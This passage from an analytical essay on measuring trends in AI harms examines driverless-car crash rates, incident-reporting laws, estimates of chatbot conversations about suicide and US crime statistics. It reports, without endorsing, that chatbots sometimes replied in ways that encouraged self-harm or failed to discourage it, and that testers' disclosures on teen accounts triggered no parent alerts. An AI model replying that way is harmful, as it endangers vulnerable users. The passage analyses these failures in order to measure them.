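They argue that these dates identify two of the most important changepoints in the DMV data. The 2016 date is too early to check. Of the other two, one comes six months after the DMV's December 2021 changepoint, and the other comes two months after its August 2023 changepoint.

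Those matches could easily be chance. Of the 74 months from January 2019 to February 2025, 56 are within six months of at least one of the five DMV changepoints, so two dates picked at random would have a 57% chance of both being that close. Abraham and colleagues did not set a maximum gap in advance, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a miss.

They also already knew about the Cruise accident and the company's withdrawal. Both were major news in the industry, and the same paper analyzes the DMV reports. They deliberately left company safety data out of the exercise, but they could still have named October 2023 from memory, without opening the database.

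Part of any improvement might come from removing the Tesla incidents rather than from expertise. Running PELT on the filtered series would help separate the two effects. For a proper test, experts could choose dates for an unfamiliar technology or commit to dates before the DMV publishes its next reports. The organizers would set the allowed error beforehand and compare the experts' score with that of random dates.

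Reading the reports is still worthwhile because they contain details that a monthly total leaves out, such as which company operated the car and where. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading finds changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk, so it can help estimate E but is of little use for h.

### Crashes per million miles

Mengesha and colleagues used the federal crash reports to find out whether driverless cars are becoming safer per mile. They counted 537 driverless-car crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Most involved only property damage.

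No agency collects the national mileage, so they had to estimate it:

1. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, puts the industry's all-time total at 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about 57 million miles for 2024, and an all-time total of roughly 113 million at the end of that year.
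2. Waymo, the largest operator, announced its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. A straight line between these gives about 170 million by December 2025.
3. Waymo accounted for 49% of the trade group's miles and 68% of the federal crash reports. If its share of all miles is 49%, the industry's all-time total is 347 million. If it is 68%, the total is 250 million. Mengesha and colleagues took the average, about 300 million.
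4. Subtracting the 113 million miles driven before 2025 leaves 187 million for the year.

On these figures, recorded crashes fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025 (5.5 using the rounded mileage). The recorded count grew by a factor of 1.9 and exposure by about 3.3, so the ratios for harm per mile and recording multiply to 0.58. If p did not change and false entries were negligible, harm per mile fell by 42%.

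The largest uncertainty in the 2025 mileage is Waymo's share:

| Waymo's assumed share of miles | Industry miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Fall from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | 54% |
| Average of the two estimates | 187 million | 5.4 | 42% |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | 21% |

The 68% figure is a share of crash reports, so it is a doubtful estimate of Waymo's share of miles. Using it as one assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as its rivals' cars, which an analyst would want to test with the data. But Waymo may well have driven more than 49% of the industry's miles by the end of 2025 if it grew faster than its rivals after May.

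The estimate may also leave out miles driven with a safety driver. Waymo's safety page publishes "rider-only" miles, driven without a human at the wheel, and its milestones may count only these. The federal count includes crashes on trips with a safety driver, so the omission would make the 2025 rate too high and the fall look too small. The straight lines probably understate the fall as well. Mileage growth was speeding up, so they are likely to put the total at the end of 2024 too high, which shifts miles from 2025 to 2024. If that total was 10 million too high and everything else was correct, the rate fell from 11.4 to 5.2.

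The rate was lower in 2025 under each of these assumptions, but the crash counts for the two years are not comparable.

### The rule change in June 2025

An amended version of the federal order took effect on June 16, 2025. The 2024 figure comes entirely from the old rules, while the 2025 figure combines five and a half months under the old rules with six and a half under the new ones. The change is a series break, meaning that counts from before and after it are hard to compare.

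Under the amendment, a company no longer has to report a minor driverless-car crash if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless its car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. NHTSA designed the exemption to exclude many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car. Companies must still report serious crashes, regardless of the cost of the damage.

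The amendment also reduced duplicate reports. Previously, if a crash involved several companies covered by the order, such as a carmaker and a robotaxi operator, each had to report it. Now one report is generally enough, unless another company has different information. NHTSA's public charts, which used to identify driverless crashes by whether the car had an automated driving system, now go by which system was switched on.

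The damage threshold lowers p for minor crashes, and the rule on duplicates lowers f. Either change would reduce the 2025 count even if the cars crashed as often as before, so the rate under the old rules would have been higher than 5.4. Waymo (2025) had to explain in the release notes for its safety data how it handled the new requirements. Mengesha and colleagues don't adjust for them. They treat both crash counts as accurate to within about 10%, and on that basis their model gives a 91% probability that harm per mile fell while exposure grew, which is too confident for a comparison across a rule change.

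At the 2024 crash rate, 187 million miles in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes, some 740 more than were recorded. If 60% of the year's crashes happened after June 16, when the amendment took effect, the amendment would have had to remove about 70% of those from the count to account for the whole fall in the rate. With the low estimate of 137 million miles, the 2024 rate would have produced about 1,290 crashes, and the amendment would have had to remove only 270, or about 35% of the crashes after the change.

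Removing 70% seems like a lot, given that serious crashes and many minor ones stayed reportable, but 35% is easier to believe if other drivers often bump into driverless cars at low speed. The crash rate probably fell, but we can't tell from these counts by how much. If the low mileage estimate is right, it may have hardly fallen.

Analysts could avoid much of the problem by counting only crashes that companies had to report under both versions, such as those in which an air bag deployed. This would leave fewer crashes to count, but the threshold for minor damage would no longer affect the trend. Analysts would still need to remove duplicates, which they could partly do using the identifier in NHTSA's data for reports about the same crash.

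More recent figures don't yet settle the matter. Espeland (2026), an analyst at NHTSA, counted 1,493 unique driverless crashes from July 2021 through June 2025, a period almost entirely under the old rules. When the agency last described its files for the new rules, they covered June 16, 2025, through May 15, 2026. Once the remaining reports for 2026 are in, analysts will be able to compare the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2026 under the same rules.

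NHTSA also expects companies to report about 5,425 driverless crashes a year, more than five times the 2025 count. This is a forecast the agency made to estimate paperwork, not a count of actual crashes.

### Reporting duties for other AI systems

Lawmakers have begun to require incident reports for other kinds of AI. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

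| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
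| California SB 53 | Catastrophic-scale harm, certain security breaches or loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar events to SB 53 | The state | No duty to publish individual reports |

None of the four provisions requires companies to report a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or automated decisions, alongside their incidents.

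The start dates also differ. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set an August 2026 start for Article 73, but the European Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which could delay most of these reports until December 2027 or later.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

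They also write that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count China as well, because a 2023 regulation there makes providers of generative AI report illegal content to the government. That rule qualifies only if one treats illegal content as an incident, and a count of reports under it would measure something quite different from a count under the European rule.

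These laws may help regulators investigate individual failures, but they will be much less useful for measuring trends. Reports will jump in the first year because companies will be newly required to file them, and the American laws set such a high threshold that later numbers should stay small. Suppose companies file four reports in one year and eight in the next. If the underlying rate is constant, chance would split twelve reports at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

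A legal duty doesn't guarantee complete records either. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems can aim to help an industry learn from failures or to hold companies accountable, and that the two aims often require opposite designs. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them. Researchers can sometimes estimate the share of events that reach an official record, though. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A similar estimate for AI incidents would show whether a rising count reflects better compliance.

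The missing data on use will be harder to work around. The AI Act also requires companies to monitor their high-risk systems after release, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, it doesn't specify how to analyze the data they collect. Researchers could piece together a national mileage for driverless cars from a trade group's totals and one company's announcements, but for chatbots they depend on what companies choose to publish about their users.

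## Chatbots and self-harm: using a company's own figures

Usually only the user knows about a conversation with a chatbot about suicide, whereas a robotaxi crash happens in public. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in a chatbot but not in her therapist, parents or best friend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police because the chats are so private, so the police are unlikely to hear of them either.

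News-based databases therefore miss almost all of this harm, and the companies' logs are the closest thing to a full record. Mengesha and colleagues used figures OpenAI published from its logs and tests to compare 2024 with 2025. They estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. The estimated fall depends heavily on how badly the older models replied, and OpenAI's other figures suggest it may have been much smaller.

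### The four-part question and the tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues call their fill-in question SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Here the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year.

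The question is how many conversations contain a bad reply, not how many people die. A conversation counts even if the user ignores the reply, and one user can account for dozens of conversations.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both years, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources and proxies
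3. experts' judgment of a plausible range
4. abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. The driverless-car rate had tier 1 evidence for crashes and tier 2 for miles, while the chatbot case has tier 2 for both. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend in wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. They found only a few documented cases a year, against about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years.

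If the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the harm in one of the four categories described earlier, each with its own suggested response:

| Outcome | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
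| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Perhaps nothing further |

### Entries that stand for many victims

To set a minimum for harm, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and the 12 described earlier for 2025. The model also estimated the number of harmful events in each entry. Those estimates total 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

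Two composite entries account for nearly all of the 2025 figure. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of chatbot personas that promote self-harm and other dangers. From 2024 to 2025, the count rose sixfold by entries, threefold by individual cases (from two to six), and at least 5,000-fold by events described. The last figure depends mostly on whether anyone published a summary that year. If OpenAI had released its statement a few months later, part of the apparent increase might have fallen in 2026.

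The OpenAI entry also confuses exposure with harm. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking could have received a bad reply, but we can't tell from the number of such users how many did. The entry can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI's figures either, because it comes from them.

A composite entry counts toward f, even if it describes more harm than every other entry combined. Analysts can avoid the problem by recording entries and estimated victims separately and leaving composites out of both trends.

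The search tool is supposed to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues still note that the database figures point in the same direction as their main estimate, but this adds little support. In a small check of which entries matched, the language model agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Mengesha and colleagues report no such comparison for the estimated numbers of events.

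### Rebuilding the estimate

The main estimate starts from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which says that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer calculated at the time that this meant about 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

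Mengesha and colleagues turn this percentage into yearly totals for the United States. They give the starting figures and the results, and the yearly averages below follow from drawing straight lines between their figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The average is about 213 million for 2024 and 575 million for 2025.
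2. About 18% of users are in the United States, or 38 million and 104 million.
3. OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from roughly 75% to 60%. Dividing by that share gives about 51 million weekly US users of all chatbots in 2024 and 153 million in 2025.
4. At 0.15%, about 77,000 people a week had relevant conversations in 2024 and 229,000 in 2025.
5. Over 52 weeks, that makes about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, counting one per person per week.
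6. They assume that 60% of these conversations received an undesired reply until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The last step gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. Their number rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate of bad conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

The yearly figures hide a sharp change within 2025:

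| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share with a bad reply | Bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

On these assumptions, bad conversations peaked at about 620,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Estimated total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it fell during the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period.

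### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%. They give 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

To get these weights, they assume that each year's true harm is 95% likely to lie between half and double the estimate, and the true exposure within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. They then draw many random values from these ranges and classify each draw. If a change is less than about 5%, they count it as flat and the draw as unclassifiable.

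The draws alone would give about 82% to mitigating and 14% to escalating. Mengesha and colleagues then make the result more cautious by subtracting the chance that the rate rose from the chance that it fell. They divide the resulting figure, about 69%, among the four outcomes and assign the rest to unclassifiable. The 58.6% score is therefore deliberately lower than the probability that the rate fell.

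Their model also draws harm and exposure independently, although they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. The rate is harm divided by exposure, so it equals that share. If the number of users is 30% too high in both years, exposure and harm are both 30% too high and the rate doesn't change. So the case for "mitigating" depends mostly on whether they are right about how much replies improved.

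### Did replies improve that much?

OpenAI measured the quality of replies mainly on conversations it selected because they were likely to go wrong. It warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the 60% and the 33% are probably far too high as estimates of what users experience. OpenAI also counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as undesired, which is a broader category than replies that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

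A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the trend. If the true rates were a tenth as high, there would be 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would still fall by 45%. The relative improvement between models matters more, and here the evidence conflicts:

| Models compared | Evidence | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | OpenAI's estimate from real traffic | 65% |
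| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | Over 1,000 hard test conversations, graded automatically | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| GPT-5, August to October 2025 | A separate benchmark of hard cases | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
| GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | 630 replies graded by clinicians | 52% |
| GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Assumed by Mengesha and colleagues | 87% (from 60% to 8%) |

The separate benchmark comes from an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report. The October version of GPT-5 did much better than the August version on all three measures. How much it improved on GPT-4o, the older model, is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues assume that GPT-4o gave bad replies 7.5 times as often as the October version, but in the clinicians' comparison it did so only about twice as often. They note that OpenAI reported some results only as charts or relative changes and gave no data for models before GPT-4o.

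If the clinicians' 52% is right for GPT-4o and the 65% from real traffic is right for the August model, then the August model was somewhat worse than GPT-4o. With the same numbers of conversations, the 2025 rate would be only about 12% below the 2024 rate, and total harm would rise by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 1.7. Mengesha and colleagues' method would then assign more than 80% to "unclassifiable".

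That calculation combines a clinical test with an estimate from traffic, so it isn't better than theirs. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of judgments. But the calculation shows that figures from the same OpenAI publication can support either a large fall or almost none. The rate had probably dropped by the end of 2025, since every measure shows an improvement in October, but the size of the drop between the two years is unclear.

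### The other weak links

The 0.15% figure describes users in late 2025, and OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially. A detector that catches a useful share of real cases will also flag some users wrongly. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

Applying the same percentage to all of 2024 is also a guess. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has become the largest use of ChatGPT. People who go to a chatbot for advice may be more likely to discuss their distress with it, though a change in the mix of requests doesn't prove that. Total harm more than tripled between the two years if only 0.075% of users had such conversations in 2024, but didn't rise at all if the share was 0.25%. The 2024 rate would be 60% in both cases.

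The estimate also uses OpenAI's figures for every other company. That mattered more by the end of 2025, when other platforms' share of traffic had grown from a quarter to about 40%. If only ChatGPT improved and the rate for the others stayed at 60%, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 42% and the total about 5 million. The result would still be "mitigating", but the fall would be smaller.

The average could also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Character platforms, which are popular with teenagers, build chatbots that tend to agree with the user. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Anthropic publishes tests of how its model, Claude, handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, but analysts could combine its results with OpenAI's only if both companies used the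 same test.

Finally, OpenAI is measuring itself. It defines a bad reply, builds the tests and decides which results to publish. It does this while defending mental health lawsuits that a California court has combined into one proceeding, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The figures may still be accurate, since the company volunteered the unflattering 0.15% and clinicians did some of the grading. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations.

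Outside testers found serious problems with a related safeguard, alerts to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The test concerned alerts, so it can't show whether the 0.15% figure or the scores for replies are right.

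### Newer figures from 2026

OpenAI's more recent publications suggest that exposure is still growing and replies are still improving, but they don't settle how 2025 compares with 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, over 50% above the 2025 average, but it did not update the 0.15% figure.

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. Without the starting rate of safe responses, readers can't work out the rate of bad ones. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% safe to 60%, which cuts bad responses by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three-quarters.

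OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on hard self-harm conversations in which the user's intent becomes clear only from context. It repeats the warning that error rates on hard cases don't represent normal traffic, and adds that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that October. Figures by age could eventually support a separate estimate for teenagers.

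The better replies of late 2025 could have a larger effect on the totals for 2026. Suppose that in 2026 ChatGPT averages 900 million weekly users, keeps 60% of the traffic, and replies as well as it did in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' method would then give about 21 million relevant conversations and 1.7 million bad ones, less than half the 2025 total. With the smaller improvement the clinicians found, the total would be about the same as in 2025.

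## US crime: police figures against a survey of victims

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures on harmful conversations because no independent count exists. The United States, by contrast, has had two national measures of crime since the 1970s. The FBI compiles the crimes that police departments record, and the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) surveys people about whether they have been victims of crime.

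Between 1973 and 1995, the number of serious violent crimes in police records more than doubled, while the number that victims told the survey they had reported to the police fell slightly. Changes in policing probably explain most of that gap. Researchers still can't fully explain a newer gap between the two sources, in the figures for 2022.

### How the two measures work

The FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting program began in 1930. Police departments send in their figures voluntarily, and the FBI estimates figures for those that send nothing. The violent crime total covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, which is roughly an attack that involves a weapon or causes serious injury. It leaves out simple assault, the most common violent crime. Under the program's older format, police count only the most serious offense in each event, so if a burglar attacks a resident, they may count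 the assault but not the burglary.

The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) normally covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or older in 150,000 households each year. A Census Bureau interviewer first asks screening questions to help people recall anything that happened in the past six months, then takes a detailed report of each event. The survey classifies each crime from those details, so victims don't need to know the legal difference between robbery and theft.

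People often remember an old event as more recent than it was, which would inflate the count of crimes. To limit this, interviewers return to each household every six months for three and a half years. People can then use the previous visit to mark the start of the period they are asked about, and the interviewer can check whether they already described an event last time.

Repeated violence is harder to count, because someone whose partner hits them every week may be unable to separate one attack from another. According to Lynch and Addington's *Understanding Crime Statistics* (2007), when a victim reported six or more similar events of this kind, the survey recorded how many there were but took details only of the latest. At the time, BJS left these "series" crimes out of its yearly estimates, which removed a disproportionate amount of domestic violence. The AI Incident Database would face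 a similar choice if it filed repeated chatbot errors as variants of one incident.

The survey also counts incidents separately from victimizations, so an attack on two people is one incident but two victimizations. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates 6.1 million violent incidents and 6.7 million violent victimizations in 2024.

### How much crime reaches the police

For each crime, the interviewer asks whether the police found out and, if not, why. Some victims fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender in trouble. Others doubt that the police would help, or consider the matter private or trivial. Tapp and Coen's latest figures show that victims or witnesses reported just under half of violent crime and less than a third of property crime:

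| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| All property crime | 30% | 30% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

The large swings for robbery and rape are hard to believe, even though both pass BJS's test of statistical significance. BJS tests many differences each year, so a few will pass by chance. These crimes are also rare. The 2024 figures come from 109,341 people, and at that year's rate of 2.2 robberies per 1,000, that sample would include at most about 240. A survey of any AI harm that few people experience would have the same problem.

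Smaller changes in reporting can still distort police figures. Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2013), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, note that the national share of household burglaries reported to police fell from 59% in 2010 to 52% in 2011. If the number of burglaries had stayed the same, this drop in reporting would have cut the police count by about 12%. Charlotte, North Carolina, recorded 7,305 residential burglaries in 2010 and 6,352 in 2011, a fall of 13%. Nobody knows whether reporting in Charlotte followed the national pattern, but if it did, burglary there hardly fell.

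### Why police figures doubled

The survey makes it possible to split the recording probability p into two parts, one for victims and one for the police:

recorded crime = surveyed crime × share reported × share recorded

Surveyed crime is an estimate of E × h, and the two shares multiply to give p. The survey provides the amount of crime and the share that victims say they reported to the police. Analysts infer the other share, the fraction of reported crimes that police record, by dividing the police count by the number of crimes that victims say they reported.

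*Criminal Victimization, 1973-95*, by Rand, Lynch and Cantor, compares police figures for serious violence with a survey of victims. To make the two sources comparable, they removed simple assault from the survey figures and added murders from police records. They also removed commercial robberies and crimes against children under 12 from the police figures. Between 1973 and 1995, the number of crimes that victims said they reported to police fell by 5%, while the number police recorded rose by 116%. The share of reported crimes that police recorded must therefore have grown by a factor of about 2.27 (2.16 / 0.95). Even if police recorded every reported crime in 1995, they would have recorded only about 44% of those reported in 1973.

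Rand and colleagues suggest that police departments improved their record systems and sent more complete data to the FBI. O'Brien (1996), in *Police Productivity and Crime Rates*, similarly concluded that police steadily became more "productive" at recording the crimes that occurred between 1973 and 1992, and that this created the upward trend in recorded violence.

Homicide can be used to test this explanation because police figures for it agree well with death records. The murder rate in 1995 was 8.2 per 100,000 people, well below its peak of 10.2 in the early 1980s, so it did not follow the rise in recorded violence. *When Choice of Data Matters* (Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer, 2015) found that survey trends in serious violence match homicide trends more closely than police trends do, and it recommends the survey for studying 1973 to the mid-1980s. Homicide isn't a perfect check, since better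 emergency care can turn a would-be murder into an assault. But for the police figures to be right, better care would have to have prevented enough deaths to mask an enormous rise in violence.

Police and survey trends in robbery are similar over the long run, but trends in rape and aggravated assault differ. Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer point out that these two crimes more often involve female victims and offenders the victim knows, and that people once tended to treat such cases as private. The two sources also diverge much less for gun assaults than for other aggravated assaults. We would expect this if changes in police judgment caused the rise, because police have less room to dismiss an assault when the attacker used a gun.

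Not all the research agrees. In *Understanding Crime Incidence Statistics*, Biderman and Lynch (1991) compared the police figures with the victim survey for 1973 to 1986. After they restricted both to the same crimes, units and population, the two series moved in the same direction, both over the whole period and from year to year. Mismatched definitions therefore caused some of the apparent conflict, but the comparison doesn't rule out better recording of assaults as another cause. It used the FBI's overall crime index, in which thefts and burglaries far outnumber violent crimes, and two series can move in the same direction by very different amounts.

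Blumstein, Cohen and Rosenfeld, in *Trend and Deviation in Crime Rates*, found that police figures and the victim survey showed similar yearly ups and downs in burglary and robbery from 1973 to 1985, but different long-term trends. Gradual improvements in recording would have this effect, because they barely change one year's figure but add up over a decade. For the same reason, an AI incident database could correctly show which years were unusually bad but still misstate the long-term trend.

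Baumer and Lauritsen (2010), in *Reporting crime to the police, 1973-2005*, found that victims also became significantly more likely to report assaults, sexual assaults and property crimes over the period, after adjusting for changes in the survey and in the kinds of crime people experienced. This increase is one reason the police figures showed a smaller fall in crime in the 1990s than the survey did. Baumer and Lauritsen estimate that it explains about half of the difference.

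The choice of source has misled research into the causes of crime. Several studies linked the rise and fall of violence to childhood exposure to lead from gasoline, and one credited the removal of lead with a 56% decline in violent crime between 1992 and 2002. Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer found the link between lead and trends in serious violence only in police data, not in the survey or in homicide figures. They conclude that the link probably comes from how police recorded crime. Lead may still harm children in ways that affect crime, but these national trends are poor evidence that it does.

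### What happens when the survey changes

The survey has series breaks of its own. In 1992 BJS introduced a new questionnaire with better screening questions and more direct questions about sexual violence. For 18 months, half the sample areas used the old methods and half used the new ones, so BJS could measure the effect of the change. The rates per 1,000 people for 1992 were:

| Crime | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Ratio |
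|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1.49 |
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.57 |
| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.03 |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.23 |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | 1.75 |

Better survey questions raised the measured rate of violence by 49% in a single year, with no change in the violence itself. They had a large effect on the measured rates of simple assault and rape, but little effect on the rate of robbery, which most victims recognize as a crime.

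To extend the series back to 1973, Rand and colleagues multiplied the earlier rates by these ratios, except for crimes such as robbery where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The method assumes that the old questionnaire missed the same proportion of crimes in 1973 as in 1992, which would be wrong if, for example, people had become more willing to talk about domestic violence. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that other methods were equally defensible.

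The adjustment can't account for the gap with the police figures, though. The new questionnaire gave a combined rate of rape, robbery and aggravated assault about 22% higher than the old one. Without any adjustment, the number of serious crimes that victims said they reported would therefore have risen by roughly 16% between 1973 and 1995, far less than the 116% in police records.

BJS redesigned the survey again for 2024 and once more ran both versions for a year. The old questionnaire gave 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, and the new one gave 28.7 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). The difference is generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report (Asher, 2026, *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). The rate for rape and sexual assault was 2.0 with the old questionnaire and 3.2 with the new one,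 while the rate for robbery was 2.2 with both.

In 2025, when only the new questionnaire was in use, the rate of violence was 25.7, down 10% from the new questionnaire's 28.7 for 2024. The fall was not statistically significant. Comparing the 2025 rate with the old questionnaire's 23.3 for 2024 would wrongly show a 10% rise. AI incident databases could avoid this mistake by applying both the old and new classification rules for a while whenever they change them.

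The rate of serious violence, which excludes simple assault, fell more sharply, from 9.9 to 7.4, or 25%. The Justice Department called this the largest decline since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026), but that comparison spans three different questionnaires. The 2024 rate also comes from only half the usual sample, and given the published margins of error, the true fall could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly 50%. The FBI reported a 9.3% fall in violent crime for 2025, which is well within that range.

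### Who and what the survey misses

The survey relies on interviews with victims, so it can't measure homicide. It also doesn't cover crimes against businesses, such as shoplifting, or violence against children under 12. Because it samples households, it misses homeless people and people living in prisons, jails and nursing homes. A comparison in Lynch and Addington's book found large differences between this survey and a survey of emergency rooms in the number of visits due to violence. One possible reason is that a household sample underrepresents people on the margins of society, who are more likely to be attacked.

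Refusals are a growing concern for surveys. In 2025, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of eligible people in those households completed an interview, so the survey interviewed only about 41% of the people it aimed for. BJS weights the answers to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct the results if victims are more or less willing to talk than others of the same age, sex and race. A government shutdown also prevented interviews in October and November 2025.

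These gaps can help explain why the two sources disagree. After 2000, police figures for rape rose steadily while the survey's stayed flat or fell. One possible reason, Lynch and Addington suggest, is that police began to record sexual abuse of young children as rape, where they had previously treated it as incest or a child protection matter. The survey would miss such a change because it doesn't interview children under 12.

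### The FBI's change of system in 2021

Until 2021, police departments could send the FBI either monthly totals or a detailed record of each incident. The FBI then stopped accepting monthly totals, and many departments were not ready to send detailed records. According to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025), the share of the population covered by the data fell from about 95% in 2020 to about 65% in 2021. A simple sum of the reports would have fallen by around 32% even if crime had stayed the same.

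Statisticians estimated figures for the missing departments, so the published crime rate didn't collapse, but it became much less certain. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives the police-based rate of violent crime a 95% confidence interval of 3.69 to 3.71 per 1,000 residents for 2019 and 3.56 to 3.96 for 2021. The 2021 interval extends about 5% either side of the estimate, so a small change between 2021 and the year before or after may not be real.

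The FBI later resumed accepting both formats. By 2023 the data covered 94% of the population, and the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the figure at 96.2% for 2025. Even when coverage was lower, the FBI knew which departments were missing and how many people they served. If a prolific contributor stopped sending articles to the AI Incident Database, its editors would have no comparable way to estimate what they had lost.

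### The disagreement over 2022

In 2023, the FBI reported that violent crime had fallen slightly in 2022, while the survey found a steep rise. Rosenfeld and Lauritsen (2023), in *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?*, wrote that nobody could say with confidence which way violent crime other than homicide had moved. The table gives rates per 1,000, with a later revision of the police figures in the last row:

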